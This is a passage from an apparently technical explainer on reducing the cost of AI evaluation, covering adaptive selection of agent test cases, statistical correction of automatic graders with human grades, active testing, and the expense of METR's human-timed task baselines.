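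But a simple rule, multiplying the failure rate by the impact, already gives 93% of this improvement. Thompson sampling without features does no better than this rule at 50 trials. Adding the features gains 10 points of impact over the simple rule, equivalent to two failures with a score of 5. At 100 trials, the simple rule is slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

Thompson sampling has a clearer advantage at 300 trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury point out that the simple rule keeps making random picks at the same rate however much evidence it has. The rule also drops cases too early. If a case that fails 60% of the time passes its first trial, its observed failure rate is zero, and so is its product. The rule then tests that case again only if a random pick selects it, which happens about once in 700 trials, or after the cases with positive products have run out of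 records. By 700 trials, all the adaptive rules have found nearly every recorded failure, so their results barely differ.

The researchers replayed each rule 30 times and found that the features' advantage was statistically significant at 50 and 100 trials. But the replays differ only in the order of the recorded results, so they show that the features help on these 70 cases but not whether they would help on others. The savings are also uncertain, because the reported fivefold gain per dollar includes the cost of the simulated customer but not the cost of the agent.

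### Counting the same failure many times

A case that fails ten times adds its impact to the total ten times. Under equal allocation, 50 trials go to 50 different cases, so the 22 failures came from 22 cases. The 44 failures found by Thompson sampling could have come from as few as three cases, since some cases have up to 17 recorded trials. Repeating a failing case a few times shows how often it fails, but a developer who wants a list of faults to fix might learn more from the 22 different cases. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not mean finding more varied ones.

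The problem could be worse in a live test. In the replay, a rule has to move on when a case runs out of recorded trials. Without that limit, a case with an impact of 5 that always fails would keep its impact times estimated failure rate near 5, and could take most of the remaining budget. A faulty test case would have the same effect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check for such faults in the airline tasks, in which language models read a failed run, the policy and the answer key to judge whether the agent or the benchmark was wrong. Checking a case's first failure this way would take little compute compared with running the case ten more times.

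The cases that never fail need checking too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, because leaving the database unchanged is enough to pass them. Some of the 24 cases may therefore be almost impossible to fail. Others may have had too few trials to reveal a failure. A case that passes six times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 39%, and one that passes 17 times in a row could have a rate of up to 16%.

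Software fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs, avoid repeats by rewarding only new behaviour. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) describes T-Scheduler, a fuzzing method that keeps a Beta distribution for each part of the program's code. When an input reaches that part, α goes up by 1 if it triggers new behaviour, and β goes up if it triggers only familiar behaviour. The method also multiplies each draw from these distributions by a second random number, which tends to be small for parts that have already produced many discoveries. Repeating a known failure makes T-Scheduler less likely to choose that part of the code again, whereas in the airline study it makes a case more likely to be chosen.

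Fuzzers can detect new behaviour automatically by recording which code runs. A tester of airline service agents could similarly give credit only for failures with a new cause, but a person or a model would have to decide whether two failed conversations have the same cause.

T-Scheduler's advantage over simple rules was also small. Over ten repetitions on a set of programs with known bugs, its best version found 477 bugs and the default rule in AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, found 472, counting a bug again each time a repetition found it. Counting each bug only once, T-Scheduler found 65 and AFL++ found 63. In a separate test of how much code the inputs reached, one of AFL++'s hand-written rules had the best or joint-best result on 16 of 19 programs, compared with 13 for the best version of T-Scheduler.

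### Impact scores and stronger agents

Impact scores can steer trials away from serious failures if they are based only on what the agent is supposed to do. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that in many tasks in tau-bench's successor, the agent should refuse the customer's request. If a customer demands a cancellation that the policy forbids, the agent should change nothing, so Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's rule could score the case as a lookup, with an impact of 1. But the likely failure is that the agent cancels the booking, which cannot be undone. A developer would do better to score each case by the worst action the agent might plausibly take.

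The study also covers only one kind of service and one agent, which was built on a 2024 model and failed about 43% of its trials. Newer models have not always been reliable on these tasks either, and in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. But an agent good enough to deploy should fail much less often, which would give an adaptive rule few failures to learn from. If the agent failed 2% of the time, 50 trials would produce about one failure. Thompson sampling would then use most of its trials on high-impact cases, which a tester can select without an algorithm.

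### Why a search for failures misstates the success rate

At 50 trials, equal allocation gives a success rate of about 57%, close to the rate in the full set of records. The 50 trials chosen by Thompson sampling with features include only about six passes, a success rate of 13%. The agent is the same in both tests, but Thompson sampling selects for cases the agent fails.

The tester can correct this with importance sampling, the reweighting used in simulated tests of self-driving cars. To do so, the tester needs to know the chance of picking each case, and can estimate it before each trial by repeating the random draws many times on a computer. As in the low-sun example, the result is unreliable if the rule almost never picks some cases.

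Averaging the results within each case and then across cases does not fully solve the problem. Cases that the rule never ran have no average, and the averages for the others tend to be too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove this downward bias for a broad class of rules that favour options with high averages, including Thompson sampling. Suppose two cases each fail half the time. The tester runs both once, then reruns the one that failed, or the first if the results are the same. On average, the measured failure rate of each case is 43.75%, not 50%. The tester is more likely to rerun a case that fails by chance, which tends to bring its average back down, and less likely to rerun one that passes by chance, so its low estimate tends to stay.

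According to *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), an average can also be too high if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop and which option to report. A developer who stops after a run of failures and reports the worst case may therefore overstate how often that case fails.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, combine both aims in a method for testing image classifiers. Four picks in five are weighted towards images that the classifier is likely to get wrong, and the fifth is random. The method then reweights the results to correct for each image's chance of selection. Because of the random picks, every image keeps at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling, so no error can get more than about five times its ordinary weight. In one test, the classifier misread 95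 of 10,000 handwritten digits. With samples of 200 images, the version guided by the classifier's confidence found 45 of these errors on average, and random sampling found 2. The two estimates of overall accuracy were about equally precise.

This works best when failures are rare. For a classifier that was wrong on 30% of images, random sampling estimated accuracy better than the researchers' combined version at 50 or 100 picks. The GPT-4o airline agent failed even more often, so the simpler solution is to split the budget between estimating the success rate and finding failures, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury advise. With 100 trials, a tester could spread 50 evenly to estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and use the other 50 to search for failures.

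Adaptive rules can also help with estimation if they choose trials to reduce uncertainty rather than to find failures. On all but one dataset in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), Thompson sampling and a greedy rule narrowed the estimates faster than running each prompt in turn. The greedy rule was slightly more efficient, so Thompson sampling's extra randomness may not be worthwhile when the aim is an estimate.

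### Choosing cases before any trial

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured both aims on ten agent benchmarks. They studied black-box test selection, which chooses tasks from their descriptions alone, without running the agent or looking inside it. They compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, plus a version of Ndzomga's rule that uses other agents' results. The table shows four of them, each used to choose a fifth of each benchmark's tasks. The error is the gap between an agent's success rates on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark. All figures are medians across agents.

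| Method | SWE-bench Verified: failures in 100 tasks | Error | tau-bench airline: failures in 10 tasks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | 5.9 | 10.8 points |
| Category partition | 29.0 | 1.8 points | 8.0 | 13.0 points |
| Boundary values | 34.0 | 8.2 points | 6.5 | 4.0 points |
| Difficulty rated by a language model | 53.0 | 25.8 points | 8.0 | 14.0 points |

Category partition groups tasks by features such as type, wording and length, then takes one from each group in turn. It had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. The boundary-value method picks extreme tasks, such as unusually long ones. In the last method, a language model rates several aspects of each task's difficulty, and the tester runs the hardest tasks first. On SWE-bench Verified, this found almost twice as many failures as random selection, but its error in estimating the success rate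 was about eight times as large. No method was best at both finding failures and estimating the success rate across the benchmarks.

The airline results are weaker evidence because each subset has only ten tasks, so the result of one task changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The boundary-value method also chose the same ten tasks for all 26 agents, so its low error may come from one lucky selection.

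The methods that targeted difficult tasks also gained less here than Thompson sampling did in the airline replay. They found at most 8 failures in 10 tasks, while random selection found about 6. Asgari and colleagues count each task once, so a method cannot raise its total by repeating a failure. Their agents also failed a median of 60% of the airline tasks, which left little room to improve on random selection.

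A tester could add the difficulty ratings to the features used in Thompson sampling. Those features helped most in the first 100 trials. Rating all 50 airline tasks cost 81 cents, and the tester can reuse the ratings for every new agent.

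## Grading the results: human raters and automatic raters

A program can grade the airline agent by comparing two databases, but someone has to read a summary to check whether it is faithful to its source, or a reply to check whether it answers the customer's question. Running a language model on another 1,000 prompts may cost a few dollars, but having people grade the results costs $5,000 at $5 per grade, the price that *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses.

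Developers often use an automatic rater, a model that grades outputs in place of a person. It costs a few cents per grade, but some of its mistakes do not average out over many grades. If it passes 70% of outputs when people would pass 62%, grading ten times as many outputs makes the estimate more precise but leaves it about 8 percentage points too high.

### Correcting the automatic grades

Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic grades with a few human ones:

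1. The automatic rater grades every output.
2. The tester picks some of the outputs at random, and people grade those as well.
3. For each of these outputs, the tester subtracts the automatic grade from the human one.
4. The tester adds the average difference to the average automatic grade.

Suppose the automatic rater passes 700 of 1,000 outputs, and people grade 100 of the 1,000. They fail 12 that the rater passed and pass 4 that it failed, so the average difference between the human and automatic grades is (4 − 12)/100, or −8 points. Adding this to the automatic rater's 70% gives a corrected success rate of 62%.

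Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, write the estimate as

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ (Gᵢ + sᵢ(Hᵢ − Gᵢ)/p)

where Gᵢ is the automatic grade of output i, Hᵢ is the human grade, p is the chance that an output goes to a person, and sᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The correction appears with probability p and the formula divides it by p, so on average each output contributes G + (H − G), which is H. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the automatic rater is. The same calculation can correct simulator scores with a few real robot trials.

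A poor rater does make the estimate noisier. Let V be the variance of the human grades and M the mean squared disagreement between the two raters. For pass-or-fail grades, M is the share of outputs on which they disagree. The standard error is

standard error = √((V − M + M/p)/n)

In the example, M is 0.16 and the standard error is 4.1 points. With the 100 human grades alone, the standard error would be 4.9 points, so the 1,000 automatic grades reduced it only a little.

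### The best share to send to people

If an automatic grade costs a and a human grade costs h, the average cost per output is a + hp, and a budget B pays for B/(a + hp) outputs. Substituting this for n, the squared standard error is

(a + hp)(V − M + M/p)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only two depend on p:

hp(V − M) + aM/p

The first grows with p and the second shrinks, but their product is always the same. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so hp(V − M) = aM/p, and the best share is

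p = √(aM/(h(V − M)))

If an automatic grade costs $0.05, a human grade costs $5, V is 0.25 (half the outputs pass) and M is 0.10, the best share of outputs to give human raters is √(0.005/0.75), or about 8%. For a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, human grading alone takes 400 grades and costs $2,000. The combined method takes 2,200 automatic grades and about 180 human ones, and costs about $1,010. It cuts human grading by more than half, but the tester has to run the system 2,200 times instead of 400.

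The table shows how the result depends on M, with the same prices and the same V.

| Disagreement M | Share sent to people | Cost compared with human grading alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 12% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 88% |
| 0.24 | 49% | 100% |

As M approaches V, the share of outputs sent to people rises towards 100% and the saving disappears. When M equals V, the automatic grades are no closer to the human ones than if the automatic rater had given every output the average grade. Even if automatic grades were free, the cost could not fall below M/V of the cost of human grading, which is 40% in the main example, because people still have to measure the disagreement.

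By this table, a rater that agrees with people on 80% of outputs saves only 12%. The tester can save more by replacing the rater's verdicts with probabilities. If it is right 80% of the time, a pass becomes 0.8 and a fail becomes 0.2. This lowers M from 0.20 to 0.16 and raises the saving to 26%. Angelopoulos and colleagues adjust their raters' scores in a similar way.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a simple check on how the budget is split between cheap and expensive grades. The expensive grades should account for the same share of the budget as of the variance in the result. In the main example, both shares are 89%. If their share of the variance is larger, the tester should buy more of them. By this rule, the paper's own experiments used too few expensive grades, which came from a stronger language model rather than a person. A tester with several automatic raters at different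 prices can use *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a method that relies on the cheaper raters when the budget is small and shifts to the more accurate ones as the budget grows.

### Sending people the doubtful outputs

A random share sends people many outputs that the automatic rater has graded correctly. The active version sends them more of the outputs where they are likely to disagree with it. If u(x) is the expected squared disagreement on output x, the best chance of sending x to a person is

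p(x) = √(a × u(x)/(h(V − M)))

The chance p(x) that a person grades output x grows with the square root of the risk, as in the tests of self-driving cars. The tester divides each correction to the automatic grade by p(x) to keep the estimate unbiased. If the formula gives a chance above 1 for some outputs, people grade all of the most doubtful ones, and a computer search finds the best cut-off.

Suppose 80% of outputs are routine and 20% are difficult, and people disagree with the automatic rater on 2% of the routine outputs and 42% of the difficult ones. M is still 0.10, but people now grade about 4% of the routine outputs and 17% of the difficult ones. The cost falls to 32% of the cost of human grading, compared with 50% when people grade a random share of outputs.

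This saving requires a good prediction of where the disagreement will be. The prediction often comes from the rater's own confidence. If the rater gives an output a probability g of passing, the expected disagreement is g(1 − g). This is unreliable when the rater is overconfident. At the prices above, an output graded with 99% confidence has about a 1 in 39 chance of going to a person. If the rater is wrong about it, the correction has a weight of 39, and a few such outputs can dominate the result.

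### How much the method saved

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both versions by replaying grades they had already collected.

| Data | Cheap rater | Expensive rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 or Claude 2.1, which reply is better | Gemma-3 4B, a small language model | Majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash | About 40% of the usual budget |
| The same, with only the most and least certain quarters | Gemma-3 4B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | About 50% of the usual budget |
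| ImageNet: is a classifier's label right | The classifier's own confidence | People | Substantial gain |
| AQA: is an answer correct and supported by a document | A model trained to check support | People | Consistent but smaller gain |
| Seahorse: is a summary faithful to its source | A model trained on such ratings | People | Small gain |

Both budget figures are for the active version at a typical error of five points. They are weak evidence about saving human time because no person graded anything in those comparisons, and the researchers had trained the cheap rater to predict the expensive one. On Seahorse, the cheap rater was so poor that even a version with access to the true disagreements gained little. In simulated pass-or-fail data where M was larger than V, sending a fixed share to the expensive rater saved nothing.

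The active version was only slightly better than picking outputs at random on AQA and the full Chatbot Arena data, because the raters' confidence varied little from one output to the next. The version with access to the true disagreements was often much better, so the weak point is predicting disagreement. Until those predictions improve, a tester can get most of the benefit from random picks.

The tester also has to know V and M before choosing p. For the budget figures in the table, the researchers took both values from comparisons between other models. Where no such data existed, they had the expensive rater grade the first 200 outputs and estimated V and M from those grades. The 200 grades still count towards the result, but the tester saves no money on them. In the $2,000 example, they would cost $1,000, and reaching the same precision would cost about $500 more, so the saving would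 fall from half to a quarter.

Public leaderboards add a further complication because they often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an October 2026 ranking of language models on mathematics in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Their method uses human votes to correct an automatic rater, and weights each vote according to how likely the platform was to choose that pair of models. In simulations it cut costs by up to 53%. They also prove that, under realistic conditions, a platform with an imperfect automatic rater must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs.

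### Active testing

The methods above include the automatic grades in the estimate. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead use a model that takes little compute to run, called the surrogate, only to decide which questions people should label with the correct answer. The surrogate predicts the answer to every question. The tester then picks questions at random, favouring those where the surrogate and the model under test disagree most.

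Because the picks favour difficult questions, the tester has to reweight them. With N questions and K labels to spend, the weight of the k-th pick is

weight = 1 + (N − K)/(N − k) × (1/((N − k + 1)qₖ) − 1)

where qₖ is the chance of picking that question. If every remaining question has the same chance, the weight is 1. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, a first pick that was ten times as likely as average gets a weight of 0.19. A poor surrogate makes this estimate noisier but not biased. Berrada and colleagues also tried an older method that estimates the result from the surrogate's own answers, and it usually did much worse.

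Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each label, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. Berrada and colleagues instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. They tested Llama 2 models on four kinds of text classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size. Their method reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random picks. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is worth about as much as having 50% more labels.

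A tester who runs the method once also needs to know how far off the result might be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted results and measures how much the average changes. Their approximate 95% intervals for the typical error of the estimate, as opposed to the model's error rate, contained the true value 88% of the time. The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the picks as independent, although each pick affects the next. In most runs, coverage was about 94% once there were at least 100 labels, so a tester with a smaller budget has more reason to distrust the intervals.

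Wrong labels made active testing do poorly on the film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model was both the surrogate and the model under test. The researchers checked the 45 reviews on which the model had the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled. Removing the reviews with very high losses solved the problem. The surrogate and the model probably agreed on the right answer, so the method rarely picked the mislabeled reviews and gave them a large weight when it did. The smaller surrogate had worked well on the same data.

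### When people disagree with each other

All these methods treat the human grade as correct. If each person makes a mistake on about 5% of outputs, two people will disagree on about 10%, and even a perfect automatic rater will disagree with a person on 5%. According to the table above, that 5% disagreement alone keeps the cost at about 29% of the cost of human grading. A tester can have two or three people grade each output, but this doubles or triples h.

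Mistakes that the human graders share are more serious. If all the graders are too lenient, the correction makes the automatic grades equally lenient. The confidence interval does not account for this leniency, because it only estimates the average grade these people would have given if they had graded every output.

How much people disagree depends on the question. The Toyota robot operators and their checkers rarely disagreed about success, but explaining a failure is much harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students looked for the earliest decisive mistake in failed agent runs, which averaged 156 steps. Two students reading the same run chose the same step 40% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. They agreed on which agent was responsible 66% of the time. The best automatic method found the reference step in 24% of runs.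 *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has three people read each run and keeps a label only if at least two agree, because locating the decisive error is "inherently ambiguous". A tester who wants a success rate can avoid most of this disagreement by asking only whether the task succeeded.

### Disagreement measured on an older model

Developers can get badly wrong results if they measure an automatic rater's mistakes once and apply the same correction to every later model, even if the rater never changes. Reusing the correction would save them a lot of reading.

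*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic raters on recordings of people doing long computer tasks. The researchers created failures by pairing each recording with the instruction for a similar task. On the harder set, GPT-5.5, which could use tools to search the recording, accepted 72% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole recording at once, accepted 94% of the successes but rejected only 62% of the failures. Their average accuracies were similar, at 81% and 78%. The table shows the success rates these raters would report for a weak agent and a strong one if the raters' error rates stayed the same.

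| True success rate | Reported by GPT-5.5 | Reported by Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 80% | 59% | 83% |

A developer who checked GPT-5.5 on the weak agent would find that it overstated the success rate by two points. Subtracting those two points from its estimate for the strong agent would give 57%, which is 23 points too low. The errors on ordinary runs would probably be smaller, since the harder set consists of recordings that Lù and colleagues chose because three other models often misjudged them. On the easier set, the average accuracies were 93% and 96%.

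The change can also come from how a new agent works. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent agents often use typed commands instead of the mouse, which leaves few screenshots for a rater to inspect. When the rater was also given the commands and their output, GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one benchmark, compared with an official 45%. Part of this gap comes from a more generous rule that counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

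Reusing the share p is much safer than reusing the correction. If a tester plans for an M of 0.10 and the new model's M is 0.20, sending 8% of outputs to people instead of the ideal 20% raises the budget needed for a given precision by only about 4%. The estimate stays unbiased because the correction comes from new human grades. Angelopoulos and colleagues reused settings this way for their Chatbot Arena results.

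### Reading long agent records

At $5 per grade, a tester who earns $30 an hour has ten minutes for each one. That may be enough for a short reply, but agent records take longer. In *AgentHorizon*, reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 of the recordings paired with the wrong instruction, or 15 minutes each. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-science run. For software repairs on SWE-bench, it cites an earlier estimate of about two hours, while an experienced engineer might need only one hour to make the repair.

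The reviewers in *Counsel* only checked errors that an automatic rater had flagged, which is easier than grading from scratch. They agreed well with one another, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Of the errors the best automatic rater flagged, about 88% were real, but only about 65% were both real and correctly explained. Checking flagged errors doesn't show how many errors the rater missed, so it cannot replace human grades of randomly chosen runs.

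Another way to save time is to have a model draft the review. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used this method on 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, because it judged fully manual work too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and made the final decisions. Their agreement was between 0.78 and 0.94 on a similar scale, much higher than in *LongRCA Bench*. However, the two studies addressed different questions, and some of the agreement may come from both people having read the same draft.

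Showing human raters the automatic grades first is a particular problem for prediction-powered inference. Suppose an automatic rater overstates the success rate by eight points, and people who see its grades first accept half of its mistakes. The measured difference between the human and automatic grades is then only four points, so the corrected estimate is still four points too high. It also looks more precise than it is, because M seems smaller. The human raters who supply the correction should therefore grade without seeing the automatic grades.

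Long runs also weaken the assumption that running the system is cheap. The method reduces reading by running the system more often, so a must include the cost of each run. If a run costs $20, an automatic grade $1 and two hours of reading $60, the best share with the same V and M is about 48%, and the total cost is only 11% lower than if people had graded every run.

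## Tests that need human participants: timed baselines and a laboratory trial

Grading a run takes minutes or hours of a person's time, but some tests take much more because people have to do the tasks themselves. A tester may want to compare an agent with a skilled worker, or find out whether a model helps a beginner do something they could not do alone. Testers cannot answer either question by running the model more times.

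METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, is known for comparisons of the first kind. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may take less than two hours on such a task, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that lists METR's measurements.

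### Timing people and fitting the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are research problems from RE-Bench, with eight hours allowed for each.

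METR calls the people it times "baseliners." For the longer tasks, they are professionals with about five years of experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. Everyone had eight hours for the RE-Bench tasks, so Kwa and colleagues instead set the length of those tasks at eight hours and used the baseliners' average score as the pass mark.

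Each agent then attempts every task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, an agent has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. The fivefold gap between 24 minutes and the two-hour horizon is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon.

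The curve averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers therefore learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones, but each new task needs its own measure of how long people take.

### Paying for attempts that fail

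The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. About 250 were on the single-step tasks and lasted seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558, at about 4.5 hours each. One of the paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the baselines cost over $150,000. That is plausible, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At that rate, 2,529 hours would cost at least $126,000 before bonuses.

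Only 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded, so the paid work averaged about 8.8 hours and cost more than $500 per success. An appendix to the paper instead gives 286 successes from about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which would make the failure rate 38% instead of 49%. The researchers had human times for 148 of the 169 tasks and estimated the other 21.

METR can at least reuse each human time for every later model, so no one has to do the tasks again. It published horizons for 33 models with the first set of tasks, so the $150,000 comes to about $4,500 per model. Testing one more model still takes METR at least one to two weeks, mostly for setting up the agent, repairing broken runs and checking for cheating.

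Kwa and colleagues discarded the failed attempts because many people seemed to fail for reasons that do not apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise, and others may have been interrupted or bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task they expected to pay more. When the researchers fitted the same curve to the baseliners' results, the human time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

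Discarding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The HCAST contributor gives an example of two tasks, one that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. If METR stops everyone at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks range from one to eight, with a geometric mean of about four hours. But 78% of people finish the first task in time and only 7% finish the second, so the failures contain most of the evidence that the second task is longer.

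Survival analysis, a method from medical research, can use evidence from abandoned attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, it assumes the task would have taken that person longer than that. Suppose two people finish in two and four hours and a third gives up after six. The successful times average three hours. The simplest survival model divides all 12 hours by the two successes, which gives an average of six hours. David Rein of METR, in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), says that using failures effectively would probably take more attempts per task. The model would also overestimate the task's length if the third person gave up out of boredom.

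ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in the human times therefore matter little for tracking the trend, but they matter a lot to a developer judging whether an agent can do a four-hour job.

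### Which people to time

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor spent 113 on a solution that still needed changes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

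METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer who does not know the project. METR (2026) also acknowledges, in a note on the method's limits, that strong engineers would be faster than its baseliners. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the results rest on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. More baseliners would make the times more precise, but METR would also have to recruit different kinds of people to answer this objection. ErnestScribbler calculates that if every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

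### How the cost shaped the tasks

The author who gave the $150,000 figure also said that good tasks are very expensive to create, so the team made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Rein likewise thinks creating tasks costs more than timing people on them.

A test of that size can support its main result but not much else. To check whether models had seen some tasks during training, the HCAST contributor repeated the analysis using only private HCAST tasks, which left 32 of the 170. The contributor calculated, by the usual square-root rule, that having so few tasks made the error bars about 2.3 times wider. Removing the easy tasks also meant dropping the oldest models, which shortened the period covered and made the error bars another three times wider. With error bars about seven times as wide in total, the analysis could hardly show whether training on the tasks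 had affected the trend.

Cost also influenced which tasks METR used. Very few carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake, which Kwa and colleagues say was partly to reduce the expected cost of human baselines. Suppose a task takes six hours at $50 an hour. Each usable completion time costs $375 on average if 80% of people succeed, but $1,000 if one mistake ruins the attempt and only 30% succeed.

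The horizon is weaker evidence for deployments in which an agent can't correct its mistakes. On most of these tasks, an agent that makes an error can notice it and try again, and Kwa and colleagues think that much of the growth in horizons comes from models adapting better to their mistakes. An airline agent that cancels the wrong booking may have no chance to fix it. Developers of such agents would want to know the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, but METR says that measuring this would take many more tasks. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 different tasks of similar length with no failures.

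### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks. The table compares it with the original set, using Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of a strong model at the time.

| | Original tasks | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
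| 95% confidence interval | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The additional long tasks made the estimate much more precise, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The confidence interval comes from resampling the tasks and the runs, so it does not account for errors in the estimated human times.

Locating the 50% point requires tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee reports a horizon of 12 hours for it, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new task set as "nearly saturated" about a month after its release.

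In May, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by the technology site The Decoder, gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model passes three of five tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 23% to 88%.

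### The hours needed for longer tasks

METR could raise the ceiling by adding tasks that take a working week or a month. The table shows the paid time for 50 tasks with three attempts each, at $50 an hour. The last column assumes ten people work 40 hours a week.

| Length of each task | Human hours | Pay | Time for ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $60,000 | 3 weeks |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $300,000 | 15 weeks |
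| 160 hours | 24,000 | $1.2 million | 60 weeks |

Timing people on the forty-hour tasks would take more than twice as many hours as all the attempts in the 2025 paper. If people attempted each task three times and half the attempts failed, about six of the 50 tasks would have no successful attempt and therefore no baseline time. Kwa and colleagues report that success rates on the longer tasks are often below 50%. At a 30% success rate, about 17 tasks would have no baseline time.

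The same 6,000 hours would cover 150 tasks with one attempt each. At a 50% success rate, this would give times for about 75 tasks, compared with 44 if three people attempted each of 50 tasks. Each time would be less precise, but errors that differ from task to task largely average out in the fitted curve. But METR would have to create three times as many tasks, and creating tasks is already the larger expense.

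Recruitment would be difficult whatever the pay. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs.

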